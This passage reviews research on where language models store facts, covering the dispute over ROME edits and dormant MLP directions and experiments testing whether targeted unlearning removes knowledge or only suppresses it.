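Many directions in an MLP layer's activation space have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, the second MLP matrix maps 3,072 activations to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the activation space are disconnected in this way. For the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly and trained a direction for each pair to turn one answer into the other. Many of these patches worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Copying the layer's entire MLP activation also had a negligible effect, which is hard to explain if the layer supplied the fact.

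In another task, GPT-2 Small had to predict which of two names should come next in a sentence. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which can't store anything about the task.

Makelov and colleagues then connected this mechanism to ROME. A ROME edit adds a fixed vector to an MLP layer's output, scaled by how well the layer's activations match the subject's key, and an intervention along one direction does something very similar. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME edits with such interventions. When they removed the disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Conversely, they showed that a successful patch along one direction means there is a rank-one edit with nearly the same effect.

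A rank-one edit can therefore work by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. Their explanation best fits the puzzling edits that Hase and colleagues reported, which succeeded away from the traced site. The experiment on layers 20 to 35 doesn't establish that edits at the traced site work the same way, because those layers lie above layers 17 and 18, where the average MLP trace and ROME's paraphrase results peaked.

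If an edit adds a pathway without removing the old association, the old answer should sometimes resurface. The LessWrong post on ROME's limits describes such behaviour. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 still placed the tower in Paris for some prompts. An edit about where cheese comes from also changed the answers for some other cheeses, but not for "fromage", the French word for cheese.

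*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines such relapses more systematically. In one example, a ROME edit changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, but the model returned to Biden when the prompt first asked whether Biden was president. The study found that certain attention heads in later layers, which ROME doesn't change, still carried the original knowledge and helped cause the relapses.

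### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called their finding an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so even a faithful account of a network will often involve some of these directions.

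To support this, Wu and colleagues returned to the tiny network and tested the direction of $h_3$, which does carry the information. This direction also has a disconnected part. After they removed that part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By that standard, the true pathway would count as an illusion.

However, the figure of 1.8 depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues left it short. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also passes the test, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The example is too small to settle whether the test is sound, so the results from real models matter more.

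Wu and colleagues also criticized those results. In the task with two names, patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that the 4.2% figure understates the effect, because the patch also removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, which is a large share for a single component.

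Wu and colleagues object to the experiment on facts for a different reason. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so they think the experiment shows only that one can make a model return a chosen answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The two sides are closer on this point than the papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov and colleagues report that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

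*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that dormant directions don't vary across normal inputs, so any intervention that moves a model's internal state along them produces a state that those inputs would not.

The objection about single pairs of facts also applies to ROME. ROME fits its new value to one fact at a time, and the paraphrases used to test an edit are about that same fact. If a direction fitted to one pair of facts is so easy to find that it doesn't explain how a model recalls them, then a successful ROME edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

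## The case that the right localization does help

Most of the experiments described so far used the model's answers both to locate facts and to judge edits. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that both practices make localization look less useful than it is. They say methods such as causal tracing find the parts of a model that extract an answer, not the parts that look the fact up. Editing the extracting parts may change the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact in the model, where another kind of question or further training can recover it. They therefore edited the layers that look facts up, and judged edits by how well they held up under such questions and training. They did this for both editing and unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

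### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo and colleagues built on earlier studies that divide factual recall into stages. The model first combines the tokens of the subject's name into one vector. In the fact lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, to that vector. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the requested property and turn it into an answer.

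Causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, score a component by its effect on the final answer, regardless of which stage it belongs to. Guo and colleagues call such methods output tracing. To find the lookup layers, they examined what happens between the name and the answer, using a different method for each of two sets of facts.

One set covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. Because there were only three possible answers, the researchers could train a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers treated the MLP layers in those ranges as the lookup layers.

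CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so for that dataset they used path patching, which corrupts the signal along a single connection between two components and measures how the output changes. They identified the attention heads and MLP layers that directly affect the answer and treated these as the extraction stage. They then measured how strongly each MLP layer affects the answer through those components, and kept the layers with the largest effects.

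Both procedures involved judgement. On the sports facts, for example, some attention heads after layer 2 also seemed to affect how the model represents the sport, but Guo and colleagues left them out because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLP layers.

Causal tracing also overlapped with the lookup layers more than expected from the argument. In Gemma-7B it favoured later MLP layers, but in Gemma-2-9B it selected some of the lookup layers as well. In one set of 16 CounterFact edits, its selection contained 36% of the lookup parameters and 30% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs. Attribution patching fits the argument better, since its selection contained 9% of the lookup parameters and 60% of those in the extraction MLPs.

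### What happened when they edited the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected components and gave the output-tracing, lookup and random selections equal numbers of trainable parameters. In the editing tasks, the model learned the new answers in the training format with nearly every selection, but the results differed between selections when the format changed.

In the athlete task, they assigned 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport and then asked about them in multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the three models, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere. No other selection did as well, including random MLP layers. This is their best evidence that the right location matters, because it compares the lookup layers with more than causal tracing's selection.

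A related task was to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows the percentage of questions the model still answered correctly (lower is better) and its percentage score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing's selection | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
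| Attribution patching's selection | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the lookup layers worked best, but training the whole model came fairly close. Most of the gap between the lookup layers and causal tracing is therefore due to causal tracing's poor results. When the task was instead to make the model say that every player of one sport plays golf, the choice of components made little difference.

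Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edits would last. They retrained the edited models on the correct sport for half of the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Relearning some of the old associations shouldn't bring back the rest if the edit had removed them, but it might if the edit had only blocked access to them. After edits guided by causal tracing, retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

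However, their appendix describes several untargeted baselines as "competitive" on this test, including random MLP layers and the whole model. The test was also informative on only one task. In the golf task, every model relearned everything, because a model retrained on half of the basketball players with the label "basketball" can apply the same label to the rest. On CounterFact, retraining never recovered more than 7%, wherever the edit was made.

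Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, and its accuracy was lowest after edits to the lookup layers. But this is partly because of where the edits were, since an edit confined to late layers can't change what the model computes in early ones.

These results are good evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide to making lasting edits. They are weaker evidence that the lookup layers store the facts, because Guo and colleagues had no independent way to check where the facts were stored.

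### Known locations: Lee and colleagues

A known-location experiment avoids this problem. Researchers train new knowledge into weights they have chosen, so they know where it is, and then test whether changing those weights works better than changing others. If targeting those weights doesn't help, better localization methods won't make targeting help.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran such an experiment after finding that three existing localization methods did worse than a random choice of weights. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The experiment had three steps.

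1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on 90% of the questions, which the model was meant to keep.
2. They chose 10% of its value vectors at random and trained only those on the remaining questions. A value vector is what one unit of an MLP layer adds to the residual stream when it is active. These vectors make up the same matrix that ROME edits.
3. They made the model unlearn the second group of questions, either by changing the vectors that had learned them or by changing an equal number of random vectors elsewhere.

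Unlearning usually damages other knowledge as it proceeds, so a comparison at an arbitrary point can mislead. Lee and colleagues used two measures to avoid this. The first combined forgetting and retention over the whole run into a single area, with larger being better. The second measured forgetting when the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its starting value.

Four unlearning methods, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. The true location had the better average in nine and the random vectors in seven. No difference was statistically significant, with every p-value above 0.3. Five random seeds are too few to prove that the locations are equivalent, but a large advantage looks unlikely. The average gap in area was never more than 0.018, whereas the choice of unlearning method changed the area by more than 0.1 in both models.

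The unlearning methods might have been too indirect to benefit from the right location, since they train on the model's answers. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each MLP layer of Llama to reproduce the outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the material. Training the random vectors worked about as well as training the true ones.

In the random condition, the weights that had learned the facts never changed, so the model could forget only if changes elsewhere counteracted them. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, though, such an edit might not last, and the main comparisons tested the models only right after unlearning.

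A later experiment in which the storage site was known agrees with the 2023 one. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) stored synthetic facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or LoRA, a set of small matrices added to those weights. Their localization score identified the storage site almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the storage site was the better place to unlearn a fact in only 17 of 36 cases, because LoRA was better in 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. As in the 2023 experiment, always choosing the same place worked better than choosing the place where the fact was stored. The unlearning score was forgetting minus damage to other abilities, so it also doesn't show how long the forgetting would last.

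### Known locations: LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about targeting. They took profiles of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset and divided the people into six groups. The profiles included details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Each group was assigned its own random 5% of the model's eligible weights, selected individually. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on billions of tokens. Text about a group changed only that group's weights, and ordinary text changed all of them. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorize the details well enough to be useful.

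The models then had to forget people from three of the groups and remember people from the other three. Boglioni and colleagues tried three existing methods and an "oracle" that could change only the weights assigned to the groups to be forgotten.

They also measured how precisely each method targeted those weights. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right groups shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from outside them, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle scored between 0.910 and 0.915 across all four kinds of data and both models, as expected, because the researchers had specified where it should act. The other methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516.

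For email addresses, the table shows the percentage of tokens that each model still reproduced correctly, and the change in its MMLU score in points.

| Method | Forget, 1B | Retain, 1B | Forget, 7B | Retain, 7B | MMLU change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
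| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

The oracle made the models forget the email addresses with little damage to anything else. In the 7B model, MemFlex did equally well on these measures even though its precision was no better than chance. For phone numbers, SimNPO caused more forgetting than the oracle in both models, but it again caused the 7B model to lose far more general knowledge.

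Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models further on other people's details and checked whether the unlearned ones reappeared. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked large parts of what they had seemed to remove. The researchers take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge and that imprecise unlearning may only hide it.

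The evidence is less clear for the other details. On numerical details, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, even though its precision was barely above chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. An edit can therefore resist recovery, at least in a test of this strength, without being well targeted. The baselines that held up in the experiment by Guo and colleagues also suggest this. Resistance to retraining is still a better measure of an edit than its immediate success, but it doesn't prove that the edit was made in the right place.

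The oracle differed from the other methods in its unlearning objective as well as in location. Its objective raises the model's error on the material to forget and lowers it on the material to keep. Boglioni and colleagues do not report applying the same objective to an equal number of random weights, which was the main comparison in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

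| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Continued pretraining, mixed with ordinary text |
| Chosen location | 10% of MLP value vectors | 5% of single weights per group, in attention and MLP parts |
| Knowledge to keep | Trained into all weights, including the chosen ones | Trained into separate weights |
| Compared with | The same unlearning at random vectors | Other unlearning methods |
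| Measure of success | Balance of forgetting and retention | The same kind of balance, plus precision and resistance to recovery |

There are several possible reasons for the disagreement, and none of these studies tests them directly.

The results may be compatible. Changing other weights might suppress an answer, but the suppression might last only if the edit changes the right ones. In that case, Lee and colleagues would have found no difference because they compared the models before any retraining. This explanation is close to Guo and colleagues' view, but it doesn't easily explain SimNPO's results on numerical details.

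The oracle's success may also have little to do with location and come instead from its objective, or from changing only a small share of the weights. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve another ability. Training only 800 located components worked better than training everything, but so did training 800 random ones. When they made a model unlearn biology facts, the located components had only a small advantage. The model got 73.6% of the questions wrong after training on located components, 71.6% after training on random ones, and 68.5% after unrestricted training. Wang and Veitch had already shown, using random attention heads, why such controls matter.

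Another possibility is that targeting helps only if the model keeps the knowledge to be forgotten apart from the knowledge to be kept. Lee and colleagues first trained every weight on the material to keep, so unlearning at the true location also changed weights involved in that material. Boglioni and colleagues kept the two apart from the start. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, using a similar masking technique to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the most separated ones under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. The unlearning methods did not use the location of the biology knowledge, so separation helped even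 without targeting. Whether it also makes targeting more useful remains untested.

The unit of location could also matter, since single weights scattered across a model may behave differently from whole value vectors. Boglioni and colleagues found that models memorized about equally well with scattered weights and with whole heads and neurons, but didn't compare how well the models unlearned.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would take a model in which the location of some knowledge is known, then apply the same unlearning objective to the weights that store it and to several random sets of weights of the same size. They would tune each run separately, stop at the same level of forgetting, compare the damage to other knowledge, and then try to recover the forgotten knowledge.

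- If the random sets do as well at first but leak more later, location matters for how long an edit lasts.
- If they do as well on both tests, the oracle's advantage came from its objective or from the small number of weights it changed.
- If they do worse from the start, location matters even for the immediate result, and the next step would be to find out why Lee and colleagues saw no such effect.

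Running the same comparison on models trained in each of the two ways would show whether the training method or the degree of separation makes the difference. Boglioni and colleagues have released their models and weight masks, so part of the comparison needs no new pretraining. The comparison should cover several kinds of data and many seeds, because results on the LACUNA models varied with both. When Qian and colleagues compared ways of choosing weights on those models, the ranking under the oracle's objective changed with the kind of data, and the top two methods, which were close, switched places when the runs were repeated with new seeds.

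### From planted facts to ordinary ones

Even a clear result would apply first to models whose knowledge researchers had deliberately confined. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may have no single location to target, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that were enough for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B to process a subject's name and state a given fact, but would not be enough if any layer were removed. They bypassed the other layers by replacing their activations with those from a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most had at least one alternative set that also worked. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by interfering with a necessary step in this processing, even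 if the fact is not stored where the edit is made. An edit to one set of layers might also leave another set able to retrieve the fact.

Transplanting weights is one way to look for where facts are stored in models trained without masks. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, on facts about particular people, then copied parts of the trained model into the original. The MLP weights alone restored about 79% as much as the MLP and attention weights together, and the attention weights alone restored 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap. For questions about a pictured person, the MLP layers that restored the most (8 to 15) overlapped with those that causal tracing had picked out (7 to 12). A transplant tests whether weights can supply a fact to a model that lacks it, which an edit that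 only overrides an answer cannot show.
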